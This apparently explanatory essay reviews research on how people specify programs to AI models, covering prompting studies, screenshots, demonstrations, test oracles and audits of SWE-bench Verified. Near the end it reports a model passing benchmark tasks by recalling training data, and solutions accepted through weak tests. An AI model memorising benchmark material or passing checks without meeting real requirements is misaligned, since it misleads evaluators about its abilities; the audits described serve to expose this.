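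About half the students then took a 45-minute lesson on prompting, and the rest took one on reading code. The prompting lesson included a template with spaces for the input, the output, how to turn the input into the output, and an example. Scores rose by 10.8 percentage points after the prompting lesson and by 1.1 after the code-reading lesson. The difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.056), and only the prompting group had practised on this type of problem.

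### Wording or missing information?

An earlier study, *StudentEval* (2023), separated the person's contribution from the model's. It collected 1,749 student-written descriptions of 48 programming problems. Models easily solved these problems when experts described them, but often failed with the students' descriptions. Since the models and problems were the same, the difference must come from the descriptions.

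An expert's text could be better because it uses the right terms or because it contains more information. Lucchetti, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Substance Beats Style*, tested both explanations. They changed the technical vocabulary in students' prompts to see if the model would do better, and traced how students edited their prompts after each failure. Weak vocabulary often accompanied failure but did not explain it. The information in the prompt predicted success. Students also got stuck making trivial edits, which rarely help because they add no new information.

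Some choices of words do matter. In their review of this work, Thorgeirsson and colleagues mention students who wrote "print" when they needed "return". "Print" displays a result on the screen, while "return" passes it to the rest of the program, so this is a mistake about content, even though it involves only one word. They also cite research in which grammatical errors, and questions in place of statements, led models to write worse code.

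The results from Auckland also point to missing information, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. Pădurean and colleagues examined 1,286 failed first prompts and concluded that leaving out key details was the most common mistake. To classify the mistakes, they listed the elements every prompt should contain and marked which were absent. Their only other category was for superfluous material, so the method could not identify bad phrasing as a mistake.

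Some of the omissions were also harmless. The researchers counted missing input names as omissions, although the tests did not require them. Between 63% and 94% of the failed prompts, depending on the problem, did not state the type of value the program should return, but a model asked to count negative numbers, for example, is unlikely to return anything other than a whole number. This may be why the number of mistakes in a student's first prompt had little to do with how many more messages the student sent. The correlations ranged from −0.02 to 0.19, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

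Failing to explain what the program should do is much more serious, and between a third and nine-tenths of the failed prompts had this problem. By contrast, one student described the sum of even numbers fully and correctly, and failed only because the tests expected a function called "foo".

The Zurich experiment shows which skills help, though it doesn't settle whether language models remove the difficulty. Students whose prompts an expert rated highly built better apps (a correlation of 0.48). The rating covered organisation and clarity, so it mixes wording with content. App quality also correlated with scores on a computer science test (0.39) and a short essay (0.29), but the essay correlation was no longer statistically significant once the researchers controlled for general reasoning ability.

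Computing knowledge therefore helped students who never saw any code, so their command of syntax can't explain the difference. Thorgeirsson and colleagues suggest that computer science courses teach people to break a problem into parts, which is also useful for describing an app.

Programmers' advantage may be modest, though. In *How Humans Communicate Programming Tasks in Natural Language* (Pickering, Williams and colleagues, 2025), people with and without programming experience described tasks to a model and to another person. According to Thorgeirsson and colleagues' summary, how people described a task, such as how freely they used examples, mattered more than their experience. Examples add information, and people can give them without technical vocabulary.

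Miller wondered whether people fail to express a complete solution or never form one. The recent experiments can't fully separate these two explanations either, because a student who leaves out a detail may not have worked it out, or may be relying on the model to supply it. In all three experiments, the desired program already existed in some form and the students could look at the examples again whenever they liked, whereas a person who wants a new program first has to decide what it should do.

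### Four programs from one request

Suppose someone tells a model, "Write a program that removes the duplicates from my contact list." The list has three entries under the name Ana Silva. Entry 1 has a personal email address and a phone number. Entry 2 has the name in lowercase, the same email address and no phone number. Entry 3 has a work email address and a different phone number. The result depends on what counts as a duplicate.

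| Rule for a duplicate | Entries left | Effect on the list |
|---|---|---|
| All fields match exactly | 1, 2, 3 | Nothing changes |
| Same email address | 1, 3 | The entry without a number is gone |
| Same name, including capitals | 1, 2 | The work address and second number are gone, and a duplicate remains |
| Same name, ignoring capitals | 1 | Only the private address and first number remain |

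All four programs fit the request and run without errors. If the list includes two different people called Ana Silva, the last two programs delete one of them.

The table also depends on the program keeping the first entry in each group of duplicates. The program could instead keep the last, which may have the more recent phone number, or merge the entries to preserve all the information. The request also doesn't specify whether the program should overwrite the original list or save a new one.

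A model has to decide each of these points. If it writes in Python, it might use the pandas function `drop_duplicates`, which by default compares all the fields exactly and keeps the first copy. The user would then get her three entries back, and she would probably notice and complain. With the third rule, the list gets shorter, as she expected, and she may not notice that the phone number is gone until she needs it.

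Like the programmer of the "ARTEMIS" test, the model has to choose a rule about capital letters, but here the user may never see the rule. Even a better model might choose wrongly, because nothing in the request or the list shows whether entries 1 and 3 belong to the same person. It would have to guess or ask the user.

### How often models guess right

In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) tested whether models meet requirements that a prompt leaves out. They drew up 20 plausible requirements each for giving travel advice, explaining code and writing product descriptions. Each prompt stated 10 of the 20. They counted an omitted requirement as guessed if the model's answers met it at least 98% of the time.

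By this strict standard, the models guessed 41.1% of the omitted requirements. They guessed 70.7% of those about format, such as beginning with a summary, but 22.9% of those that apply only under some condition, such as warning a traveller about the weather. A comparable requirement for the contact list would be to keep both numbers if two entries for the same person have different ones. A user thinking about ordinary duplicates could easily forget to mention it.

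The guesses were also unstable. When the researchers varied which other requirements a prompt contained, results for omitted requirements varied more than twice as much as results for stated ones. After a model update, 5.9% of the omitted requirements lost more than 20% in accuracy, almost twice the rate for stated requirements. When the prompt did not ask for text that is easy to skim, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o was 48% less likely to produce it than the May 2024 version.

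Writing down every requirement is only a partial remedy, because models follow requirements less reliably when a prompt contains many of them. When a prompt contained a single requirement, the models met it 98.7% of the time. With 19 requirements in one prompt, the average fell to 85.0% for GPT-4o and 79.7% for Llama 3.3, a smaller model. Some requirements conflicted, but the models also met others less often without any obvious conflict.

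The three jobs produce text rather than programs, so the percentages may not apply to code. In the one case study that involved building websites, a small model met only 44% of the 25 requirements in a prompt that developers had shared online. Cutting the prompt to just over a quarter of its length raised this to 47%. The models in the main experiment date from 2024 and early 2025, and the stronger ones guessed more, so current models probably do better.

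For someone who needs the model to write a program only once, the instability matters less than these figures suggest. The model makes its guesses while writing the code, and the program then treats duplicates the same way every time. Those guesses can change if the user asks for a new version. In *StudentEval*, even successful student prompts led models to write several programs that behaved differently. But a computer-use agent that cleans up the contact list by clicking through it may choose differently on every run.

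People usually discover a missing requirement when something goes wrong. Yang and colleagues give a formula for how many examples a person must inspect to discover one with probability *p*:

*N* = log(1 − *p*) / log(1 − *q*)

Here *q* is the chance that a single example reveals the problem. It equals the share of examples to which the requirement applies, times the share of those in which the model violates it, times the chance that the person notices the violation. If a requirement applies to 20% of examples, the model violates it in half of those, and the person notices every violation, *q* is 0.1. She must then inspect 29 examples to have a 95% chance of finding the problem. If she notices only half the violations, she must inspect 59.

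### Showing people what the model understood

A user could find a wrong default sooner if she could see how the model interpreted her request. *What It Wants Me To Say* (Liu, Sarkar and colleagues, 2023) describes a spreadsheet tool that shows this. The model turns the request into code, and the tool translates the code back into plain-language steps in a standard form, which the user can edit. For the contact list, a step might read "remove every row whose name matches an earlier row", and the user could replace "name" with "email address".

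Researchers have since tried other ways to make a program's behaviour visible and editable. *Exploring Direct Instruction and Summary-Mediated Prompting in LLM-Assisted Code Modification* (2025) compares two ways for developers to change code, by telling the model what to do and by editing a plain-language summary of the program. In *Direct Manipulation and Natural Language Programming, Together at Last?* (2026), users could also edit by direct manipulation, acting on things on the screen instead of describing the change. This made it easier for them to interpret the model's edits and understand what the model could do.

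Such tools help only if the user recognises a bad choice when she sees it. The rule about matching names looks harmless until she remembers that she knows two people called Ana Silva. Confirming a few test cases could remind her, but somebody has to think of the right cases.

Many people doubt that they can check a model's work. In a survey of students for *Is This Code Mine?* (2026), 61% believed they could write instructions that would get an agent to produce the result they wanted, but only 36% believed they could judge whether the code was correct. In a survey for *From Prompting to Verification* (2026), non-developers reported giving the model less context than novice and professional programmers did, and having more breakdowns or confusion when checking the result.

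Confidence in working with language models is a poor guide to ability. In the experiment by Tran and colleagues, students who took the lesson on reading code became 21.9 percentage points more confident about working with the models, but their scores barely changed. Among the students in Zurich, the most frequent users of language models built slightly worse apps, though this could be because weaker writers use the models more.

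Even when a program visibly fails, a novice may not know what to tell the model. *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025) cites a user without professional training who pasted 31 error messages in a row into the chat. The students in Auckland more often reported trying to state their intention more clearly or looking at the pictures again than studying the failed tests or tracing the code. Rereading the problem can reveal a missing detail, but only because someone else had already included that detail in the pictures.

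### Syntax and decisions

For small programs, syntax is no longer much of an obstacle. The students in Auckland mostly agreed that describing a problem was easier than coding it (an average of 3.8 on a five-point scale). One said they understood the logic of the tasks but often struggled with the exact syntax. *Vibe Coding with Google AI Studio Case Study* (2026) describes a woman trained in educational management, with no software development background, who built an app for organising school trips. We can't tell from one case how often others would succeed, but before language models she would have needed a programmer or a long course.

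However, she first wrote a document specifying the app instead of a one-line request. She then tested what the model produced and had it correct the errors, some of them significant. The model did the coding, but she still had to decide how school trips should work and notice when the app handled them incorrectly.

Handing that part to another model does not seem to work well yet. *Why Human Guidance Matters in Collaborative Vibe Coding* (Hu, Marjieh and colleagues, 2026) reports 20 experiments with 737 people. People gave effective high-level instructions for vibe coding, while instructions from an AI system often made performance collapse. Better models will probably guess more of the details that most users want, but they will still need to be told or find out about requirements that depend on one user's circumstances, such as whether she knows two people called Ana Silva.

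## What can a screenshot or a demonstration specify?

People often know what something on the screen looks like without knowing its name. Someone who needs help with an unlabelled icon can crop it from a screenshot instead of thinking of the right search term. A picture can also show how a finished page or spreadsheet should look, and a recording can show how to carry out a task.

Novices who describe a program in words tend to leave out details. A screenshot includes every visible detail, even those they didn't think of. But it also includes details they don't care about, such as the date in the corner or the names in the sample data, and it doesn't show which ones matter.

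### Pointing at a control

A script that operates software needs a way to identify each button. Many older tools used the button's name, which may be missing, or its position, which changes when someone moves the window. *Sikuli* (Yeh, Chang and Miller, 2009) introduced a tool that lets programmers use a cropped screenshot of the button instead. The command `click()` with a picture of a close button between the brackets finds that button on the screen and clicks the middle of it. This works with any program that displays its buttons, even if its developers did nothing to support automation.

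To find a small picture, such as an icon, Sikuli compares it with each part of the screen and scores how similar they are. This would be too slow for a large picture, such as a whole window, so Sikuli looks for the picture's distinctive patches instead, such as corners. Each patch it finds implies a location for the window's centre, and if many patches imply the same location, the window is probably there.

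A screenshot doesn't specify how closely the screen must match it, so the programmer has to decide. Sikuli lets the programmer set the required similarity from 0 to 1, where 1 means an exact match. If the threshold is too low, Sikuli finds matches all over the screen. One of the sample scripts watches a bus-tracking map and alerts the user when the bus marker reaches a particular street corner. It requires a similarity of only 0.7, because the background around the marker changes as the bus moves.

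In the bus script, the pictures identify the street corner and the marker. Everything else is Python code, including the instructions to check every 60 seconds until the marker appears and then display a message. A picture of a close button also can't specify which one to click if three windows are open. The programmer can write code that restricts the search to one window, but she has to anticipate the problem.

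The paper's user study tested a different feature, which searches help documents. Twelve people, including a waiter and a retiree, looked for information about dialog boxes. They took an average of 4.0 seconds to select part of the screen as their query, compared with 8.6 seconds to type keywords, and they judged the results about equally relevant. Nobody in the study wrote a script, so we can't infer from it that non-programmers could automate a task with pictures.

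### Keeping the pictures up to date

Software testers have used Sikuli and similar tools to run the same checks on each new version of a program. These scripts can fail when a button looks different, and *Accelerating Test Automation through a Domain Specific Language* (2018) gives a new screen resolution and a new background colour as examples. Scripts also need many pictures. Choosing an option from a dropdown menu takes two, one of the menu and one of the option. *Visual GUI testing in practice* (2020), an industrial case study of Sikuli and a similar tool called JAutomate, reports failures in image recognition and scripts that went out of sync with the software they were testing.

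Alégroth, Feldt and Kolström (2016), in *Maintenance of Automated Test Suites in Industry*, measured how much work the upkeep takes. Saab had a set of Sikuli tests for an air-traffic management system, but had used them so little that they no longer ran. A researcher and a Saab employee updated 22 scripts for a new version of the system, taking an average of 110 minutes per script, compared with 252 minutes to write one. They spent about 66 minutes on each script's logic and 47 on its pictures, but the difference was not statistically significant.

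They then adapted the scripts to a similar system for another airport, which took only 23 minutes per script. This time the pictures took longer (about 17 minutes) than the logic (about 7). It seems that small changes to a program mostly affect its appearance, while larger ones also change the steps of a task. Alégroth and colleagues found pictures easier to update than logic, because taking a new screenshot takes less thought than revising a procedure. These measurements come only from Saab, though, and its system suited Sikuli well because the controls rarely covered each other.

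### Showing the wanted result

Designers often draw a page before anyone writes its code. Screenshot-to-code systems, also called design-to-code systems when they start from a designer's file, turn such a picture into a working page. *A Survey of Image-to-Code Generation for Software Engineering* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) covers 150 systems that generate code from pictures, including sketches and diagrams. One advantage of specifying a page with a picture is that the same picture can be used to check the result, since a program can display the generated page and compare it with the original.

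By that standard, models were already good at copying single pages in 2025. Design2Code, a common test, uses 484 real web pages and scores copies on features such as text, position and colour. *VisCodex* (2025) reports scores of about 90 out of 100 for GPT-4o, a model from 2024.

However, a page can look right and do nothing. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *UI2App*, gave six models sets of screenshots from 95 web apps, with no description of how the apps should behave. One score measures how closely the size, text, position and colour of each block match the original. Another measures whether the app does what the screenshots imply. It covers seven kinds of interaction, such as opening a menu, filtering a list or checking a form. Each kind receives a result of 1 if it works, 0.5 if it partly works and 0 if it fails. The score for an app is approximately

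(sum of weight × result) / (sum of weights)

The weight is 1 for something confined to one part of a page, 2 for changes to shared data and 3 for anything the app must remember when the user moves to another page. Suppose the screenshots imply a menu (weight 1), a search filter (2) and a shopping cart (3). If the menu works, the filter partly works and the cart does nothing, the score is (1 × 1 + 2 × 0.5 + 3 × 0) / 6, or 33 out of 100.

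| Model | Apps that run, after up to three repairs | Visual likeness | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100.0% | 71.3 | 36.8 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 76.8% | 55.5 | 19.7 |
| Qwen3.5 | 82.1% | 58.5 | 15.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 97.9% | 73.2 | 8.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.2% | 58.8 | 6.9 |
| GLM-4.6V | 52.6% | 33.2 | 4.6 |

Gemini's copies looked most like the originals, but it came fourth on behaviour. Its copy of one online shop looked more like the original than Claude's did, but the cart stayed empty after a tester added two items. Apps that don't run score zero for visual likeness, which explains much of the variation in those scores. All six models did badly at keeping information from one page to the next, where Claude scored 15.8 and the others at most 3.5.

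Another AI model assigned the behaviour scores by examining the code and screenshots. On 45 of the apps, it ranked the six models in the same order as people who had tried the apps. Newer models may well score higher.

The low scores don't prove that the screenshots contained too little information. The test counts only behaviour that experts could infer from the screenshots, and Claude inferred far more than Gemini from the same ones. But where the screenshots leave a choice open, Chen and colleagues accept any of the options. For example, a search box looks the same whether it responds to each letter, the Enter key or a button, so a person who wanted a particular one would have to say so.

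### One spreadsheet, two formulas

Suppose a shop owner gives an agent a screenshot of a finished spreadsheet and asks it to fill in next month's sheet the same way. The screenshot shows four orders, of 50, 80, 120 and 200 euros, and the discount for each. Two formulas that produce exactly these discounts are:

- Formula A: `=IF(A2>100, A2*10%, 0)`
- Formula B: `=IF(A2>=90, MIN(A2*10%, 20), 0)`

Formula A takes 10% off any order over 100 euros. Formula B takes 10% off any order of at least 90 euros, up to a maximum discount of 20 euros.

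| Order | Discount in the screenshot | Formula A | Formula B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 80 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 120 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 200 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 95 (next month) | Not shown | 0 | 9.50 |
| 300 (next month) | Not shown | 30 | 20 |

Many other formulas fit. The minimum order could be anything above 80 and up to 120 euros, and the maximum discount could be 20 euros or more. More rows would narrow the range for the minimum, but they can't rule out a maximum discount that no order in the list is large enough to reach. The owner may also have typed the discounts in by hand, in which case correcting an order wouldn't change its discount.

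An agent could read every number in the screenshot correctly and still choose the wrong formula. If the owner had clicked on a discount before taking the screenshot, the formula would probably have appeared above the sheet. But then the screenshot would specify the rule only because it contained code.

### Showing the procedure

In programming by demonstration, a person performs a task while software records her actions and turns them into a program. The simplest recorders repeat the same clicks and keystrokes. This can fail if a window moves, so the software needs to work out what each click was aimed at. A click on "Send" could mean that point on the screen, the button with that name or anything that looks like that button. Automated testing tools have used all three, starting with screen coordinates.

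Sometimes people only want a demonstration repeated exactly. Developers who receive a video of a bug, for example, need to reproduce what the user did. According to Zhang and colleagues, a system called V2S+ recognises the gestures in such videos and reproduces about 90% of the actions.

It is much harder to infer from a demonstration what to do in new cases. A woman might show her computer how to file email by dragging one message into a folder. The message is at the top of the inbox, is unread, comes from a printing company, has "invoice" in the subject line and has a PDF attached. Any one or more of these five properties could be the reason she moved it, which makes 2<sup>5</sup> − 1 = 31 possible rules. In general, one example with *k* recorded properties fits 2<sup>*k*</sup> − 1 rules of this kind.

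A second example can eliminate most of the 31 rules. If she also moves a message that is from another company, further down the list and already read, but has "invoice" in the subject line and a PDF attached, only those last two properties can matter. Three rules remain, because the software could require the word, the PDF or both. If she then moves a message with a PDF and the subject "Your March bill", the only rule left is to file every message with a PDF. But she may have been filing the bills she had already paid, a rule that was never among the 31 because the software didn't record payments.

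The messages she leaves in the inbox could also help, since the right rule must not apply to them. But the software would need to know that she left them there on purpose and hadn't just stopped before reaching them. The software could also highlight the messages it is about to move and let her object. Sikuli's editor has a similar preview, which marks everything on the screen that matches a picture at the current threshold.

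Some recent systems combine a demonstration with a picture of the interface. Zhang and colleagues describe one, ReDemon-UI, in which the user starts with a mockup that doesn't yet respond to clicks and demonstrates what should happen. The software infers what the app has to keep track of and generates the missing code, sometimes with a language model. Zhang and colleagues think systems like this, which keep a person involved, are the most practical option for now.

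### What a picture leaves out

The discount and email examples both involve conditions the person never stated. Several other kinds of requirement are easy to put in a sentence but hard to show in a picture.

| Requirement | In a sentence | In a screenshot of the result |
|---|---|---|
| Condition | "File a bill only if I have paid it" | Some bills in the folder and some outside |
| Exception | "Give every product a blue button except the sold-out one" | One grey button among blue ones |
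| Prohibition | "Don't open the salary file" | Nothing, since the file looks the same either way |
| Behaviour over time | "Log the user out after ten idle minutes" | The page before or after |
| State not displayed | "Save a copy on the shared drive" | The open document, wherever its copies are |

The exception is at least visible, but an agent could take the grey button for a mistake and correct it. *Pattern over Pixels* (2026) tests for this by making a small change to one of several repeated parts of a page and checking whether the model's code preserves the change or restores the pattern. Scores for the whole page can stay high despite such an error, because almost everything else still matches.

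A recording helps specify behaviour over time because it shows the order of events. It helps much less with prohibitions. If someone never opens the salary file in her demonstration, the agent can't tell whether she was avoiding it or just didn't need it. She could draw a red cross over the file in a screenshot, but that works only because people have agreed on what a red cross means, as they have with words.

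Screenshots also leave out information about controls. Sikuli couldn't use anything behind another window, in another tab or further down the page. Even a visible control can be unclear. *TACTILE* (Liu, Zhong and Shi, 2026) gives the example of the word "Send". A screenshot usually doesn't show whether the word belongs to an enabled button, or whether the program has a built-in command for pressing it. It also may not show which field will receive the next keystroke. An agent that clicks "Send" and sees no change can't tell whether it missed the button, the button was disabled or the program is slow.

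The operating system often has this information, because screen readers for blind users need it. Liu and colleagues' software, Tactile, gives the agent this information as text, together with any words it can recognise on the screen.

### Pictures and words together

A short sentence and the shop owner's screenshot can each resolve the main ambiguity in the other. "Take 10% off above 100 euros" could mean 10% of the whole order or 10% of the part above 100, so the discount on an order of 120 euros would be either 12 euros or 2. The screenshot shows 12, which fits only the first reading. The screenshot alone would also fit a minimum order of 90 euros, which the sentence rules out. The owner would still have to mention any maximum discount.

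There is some evidence that people benefit from having screenshots alongside text. Yeh and colleagues cite a 1995 experiment by Harrison in which people learned faster from tutorials with screenshots than from text alone. They also cite a study by Knabe from the same year in which users often had trouble finding the pictured controls on their own screens.

Agents benefit from having text about the screen as well. Liu and colleagues found that Tactile, which provides such text, raised the success rate of OpenAI's agent Codex on a set of Mac tasks from 41.1% to 50.0%. The gain was larger in programs that provide good information for screen readers (from 45.2% to 55.3%) than in others (from 27.8% to 33.3%). But Tactile also lets the agent press some buttons directly instead of clicking at a point, so the text may not account for the whole improvement. The text also describes the screen rather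 than what the user wants.

*FronTalk* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) compares words and pictures as ways to make the same request. The test contains 100 conversations, each with ten requests to build or change a website. GPT-4o played the user and made each request either in text or by adding sketches, arrows and short written labels to a screenshot. Ten of the 12 models that accept images met fewer of the requirements when the requests were pictures. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, met 75.0% with text and 68.7% with pictures.

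Some models copied a sketch of the layout without making anything in it work, and some missed written labels in crowded pictures. GPT-4o's drawings matched the intended request slightly less closely than its sentences did, which may explain part of the difference.

Claude Sonnet 4 was one of the two exceptions, with 45.5% for text and 59.3% for pictures. It may not have understood the pictures better, because it undid far more of its own earlier work in the text version (22.8% compared with 10.6%). An AI model played all the users, so the experiment tests how well models interpret the two forms, not whether people find it easier to draw a request or write it.

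## What does software testing show about stating correct behaviour in code?

A sentence can express the conditions and prohibitions that a screenshot leaves out, but somebody has to interpret it, whereas code leaves nothing to interpret. A software test is a short program that runs another program and checks whether it behaved correctly, so its author must state the correct behaviour exactly. Programmers have been writing tests for decades, and researchers have examined some of these tests for mistakes.

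### The test oracle problem

Testing a program requires an input and a way to judge what the program does with it. Barr, Harman and colleagues (2015), in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, call whatever makes this judgement a test oracle, a term that dates to William Howden's work in 1978. They point out that software has become much better at generating inputs, but that this doesn't help anyone decide which outputs are right. Most industrial testing has no formal specification to compare the outputs with, so a tester has to judge each result herself.

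Sometimes even an expert can't judge a program's result by looking at it. In 1982, Elaine Weyuker described "non-testable" programs, which people write "in order to determine the answer in the first place". If engineers write a program to calculate how a new bridge will sway in the wind, they have no list of correct answers to check it against.

An oracle can be wrong in two ways. A false pass accepts work that is wrong, and a false fail rejects work that is right. Barr and colleagues define both against an imaginary oracle *G* that always gives the right answer. For a real oracle *D* and any behaviour *a*:

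- *D* is sound if *D*(*a*) ⇒ *G*(*a*), so that everything it accepts is right.
- *D* is complete if *G*(*a*) ⇒ *D*(*a*), so that it accepts everything that is right.

An oracle can easily avoid false passes by rejecting everything, or avoid false fails by accepting everything. But according to Barr and colleagues, an oracle can't in general be both sound and complete.

### Partial answers

The simplest oracle is an expected value. A tester of a payroll program can work out that 38 hours at $10 an hour come to $380, and write a test that requires exactly that number. The test is precise, but it covers only one input, and someone has to work out the answer first. When several answers would be reasonable, this kind of test also wrongly fails a program that gives a different one.

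A tester who doesn't know a program's correct output can still state a property that every correct output must have. For a payroll program, one such property is that wages are never negative. This check works for any number of employees, but a program that pays everybody nothing would also pass it.

Another option is to compare related runs of the same program, which is called metamorphic testing. Barr and colleagues give the example of a program that calculates powers of the number *e*. Few people know the value of *e*<sup>0.3</sup>, but anyone who knows the rules for powers can work out that

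*e*<sup>0.3</sup> × *e*<sup>−0.3</sup> = 1

A tester can therefore run the program on 0.3 and −0.3 and check that the results multiply to 1. Researchers have tested search engines in a similar way, by checking that a search for pages that match either of two queries never returns fewer results than a search for one of them alone. These relations are also only partial oracles, because a program that returned 1 for every power of *e* would pass the multiplication test.

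Testers can also compare a program with its previous version, assuming the old version was right, or with a program someone else wrote independently. The first comparison fails when the requirements have changed, and the second fails when both programmers misunderstood the requirements in the same way.

Software can also propose the properties. A tool called Daikon watches a program run and lists rules that held every time, and a person then decides which of them are real requirements. Barr and colleagues cite an experiment in which people misclassified half of the incorrect rules. People evidently find it difficult to spot an error in a precise rule, even when they don't have to write the rule themselves.

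Writing out rules systematically helps people find gaps. In a method by Prowell and Poore, an analyst goes through every possible sequence of inputs and writes down how the program should respond to each. Barr and colleagues say this tends to reveal many missing and inconsistent requirements. However, the number of sequences can grow exponentially, so the analyst has to group similar ones.

### Testing a sorting function

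Sorting is a good example because almost everyone knows what it means. Suppose a tester wants to check a function that sorts numbers from smallest to largest. The obvious property is that each number in the output is no larger than the next:

output[*i*] ≤ output[*i* + 1] for every position *i* except the last

A function that always returns an empty list passes this test, because an empty list contains no two numbers in the wrong order. The tester forgot to say that the numbers themselves should stay the same. She could add that the output must be as long as the input and contain the same values. The table shows what happens for the input 3, 1, 3.

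| Output | In order | Same length | Same values, ignoring repeats | Same values, the same number of times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty list | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| 1, 2, 3 | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| 1, 3 | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| 1, 1, 3 | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| 1, 3, 3 (correct) | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |

The fourth output passes the first three tests even though the function replaced a 3 with a 1. Only the last column, combined with the order, rules out every wrong answer.

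*Using Relational Problems to Teach Property-Based Testing* (Wrenn, Nelson and Krishnamurthi, 2020) examines how well students at Brown University write such tests. Students in an accelerated introductory course wrote a checker for functions that sort a list of people by age. They had five days and could consult a working sorting function. The researchers excluded three of the 205 checkers as too broken to analyse and tested whether the other 202 enforced three properties of the sorted list: correct order, the same length as the original, and the same elements. Fifty checkers failed to enforce at least one of these. Four missed errors in the order, 16 missed a wrong length, and 34 missed people who had been added, removed or changed.

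A year later, Nelson, Rivera and colleagues (2021), a team that included the same three researchers, reported in *Automated, Targeted Testing of Property-Based Testing Predicates* that these properties did not guarantee a correct sort, because they allowed mistakes with repeated entries. The team corrected the definition of "same elements" and used software to generate many more wrong outputs. The better of their two methods found 76 checkers that failed to enforce the corrected property, compared with 34 before. Part of the increase came from the extra test cases, since the same method found 46 with the old definition. The method found only eight checkers that overlooked errors in the order.

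Most of the students evidently knew what sorting is. They stated the part the word "sort" brings to mind but were much more likely to miss the part people take for granted. Miller's students had similarly written what a clerk should do if a condition was true but never what to do if it was false. A program might throw away half the employee records while sorting them, which a clerk would not do.

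Even experienced test writers can miss cases. In another Brown course, students wrote checkers for programs that order items when some must come before others. The teaching staff had refined their tests of these checkers over several years. But every test output that repeated an item also contained an item that didn't belong, so the tests could not reveal that a checker ignored repeats. The staff's tests found 135 faulty checkers, and the generated tests found 159.

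Even the complete definition of sorting leaves some things open. If Ana and Ben are both 40, either may come first. Wrenn and colleagues deliberately allowed this, but someone whose list was already alphabetical might expect people of the same age to stay in that order. The definition also doesn't specify whether the function may overwrite the original list, how long it may take, or what it should do with someone whose age is missing. A tester can't tell from the word "sort" which of these matter, so she has to decide.

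### Tests that click through an interface

In the sorting example, the program returns its result directly to the test. A test of a graphical interface first has to find the right button, so the programmer has to specify what makes it the right one. For example, a script might have to click "Send" in a browser-based email program.

| How the script identifies the button | What can break it |
|---|---|
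| An internal name, such as `send-btn` | A programmer renames the button while tidying the code |
| The visible word "Send" | Someone changes it to "Send now" or translates the page |
| Its position in the page's structure | Someone adds another button ahead of it |
| A cropped screenshot | The button gets a new colour or font |

In each case the test fails even though users can still send their email. The requirement was that a user can send a message, but the script also requires the button to have a particular name, word, position or appearance, because it uses that feature to find the button. Developers can reduce the problem by giving the button a special name for tests and agreeing never to change it.

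Changes like these can also cause a false pass. If a script clicks a new "Save draft" button instead of "Send" and then only checks that the message window has closed, the test will pass even though no message was sent.

Finding buttons more reliably would remove only part of the maintenance work, because the scripts' logic also needs updating, as it did at Saab.

A flaky test is one that can both pass and fail on the same code, often because of timing. Suppose a script clicks "Save", waits one second, and then looks for the word "Saved". The test passes if the server takes 0.8 seconds and fails if it takes 1.2. The programmer can make the script wait until the word appears, but she has to set a limit, or the test might never end. If she chooses ten seconds, she has specified how slow the program may be, although probably nobody discussed that with her. Tests can also be flaky because they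 depend on today's date or on data that another test left behind.

Rare failures add up when there are many tests. If each of 200 tests has a 1% chance of failing for no good reason, and the failures are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.99<sup>200</sup> ≈ 0.87

Programmers would then get a false alarm in about seven runs out of eight, and might stop paying attention to failures. They could rerun each failed test and count it as a failure only if it fails twice, which would reduce the chance of a false alarm to about 2%. But this also hides real faults that occur only occasionally. If a fault appears in one run out of ten, the test would report it in only one out of a hundred.

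### Audits of SWE-bench Verified

Tests of AI models that write code offer an unusual chance to see how well professional tests define correct behaviour, because many different programs attempt the same task. SWE-bench, the best-known collection, has 2,294 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task includes a real problem report, called an issue, that the project's developers have already solved. A model receives the issue and the code from before the fix, and has to change the code to solve the problem. It passes if its version satisfies the tests that the developers supplied with their own solution, which the model doesn't see.

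In 2024, OpenAI paid 93 software developers to remove tasks with vague descriptions or unfair tests. Other professionals had written the tests. Three of the developers independently reviewed each of 1,699 tasks, and OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks that passed.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a second review of 138 of these tasks, which OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers examined each task, and they found serious flaws in the tests or the description of 82 (59.4%). The 138 were the tasks most likely to have flaws, so this percentage doesn't apply to all 500. The 82 flawed tasks make up about 16% of the full set, but the audit doesn't show how many of the other 362 are flawed.

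The most common flaw, in 35.5% of the audited tasks, was a test that accepted only one way of writing the solution. In one task, the issue was a request for a diagram tool to show the types that programmers have declared in their code. The developers had solved this with a new function called `get_annotation`, and their tests load that function by name. The name does not appear in the issue, so a model that solves the problem with a differently named function fails. Such a test is much like the interface script that depends on the position of a button.

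In another 18.8%, the tests checked for something the description had left out. For example, the developers of a mathematics library fixed three problems at once and their tests cover all three, but the task describes only one. Models often solved that one but failed the tests for the other two. The remaining 5.1% had other flaws.

OpenAI also found that models had been trained on some of the tasks and solutions. Its GPT-5.2 model solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. The tests for one of these tasks require a new setting called `edit_only`, which the task description doesn't clearly specify. The model's reasoning shows that it recalled the setting from the software's release notes. A model can therefore pass an unfair test because its training data included the unstated requirement.

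That audit looked at tasks that models often failed, so it was bound to find mostly false fails. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) had already looked for false passes among solutions that three AI tools produced for SWE-bench Verified. SWE-bench runs only the test files that the developers changed when they fixed the issue. When the researchers ran all of each project's tests, 7.8% of the accepted solutions failed.

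They then had a language model write new tests to expose differences between the accepted solutions and the developers' own. The two behaved differently in 29.6% of cases. A different solution isn't necessarily wrong, particularly if the issue was vague. The researchers examined 77 of the solutions that differed by hand and judged 28.6% of them definitely incorrect. They estimate that false passes had raised the tools' scores by about six percentage points.

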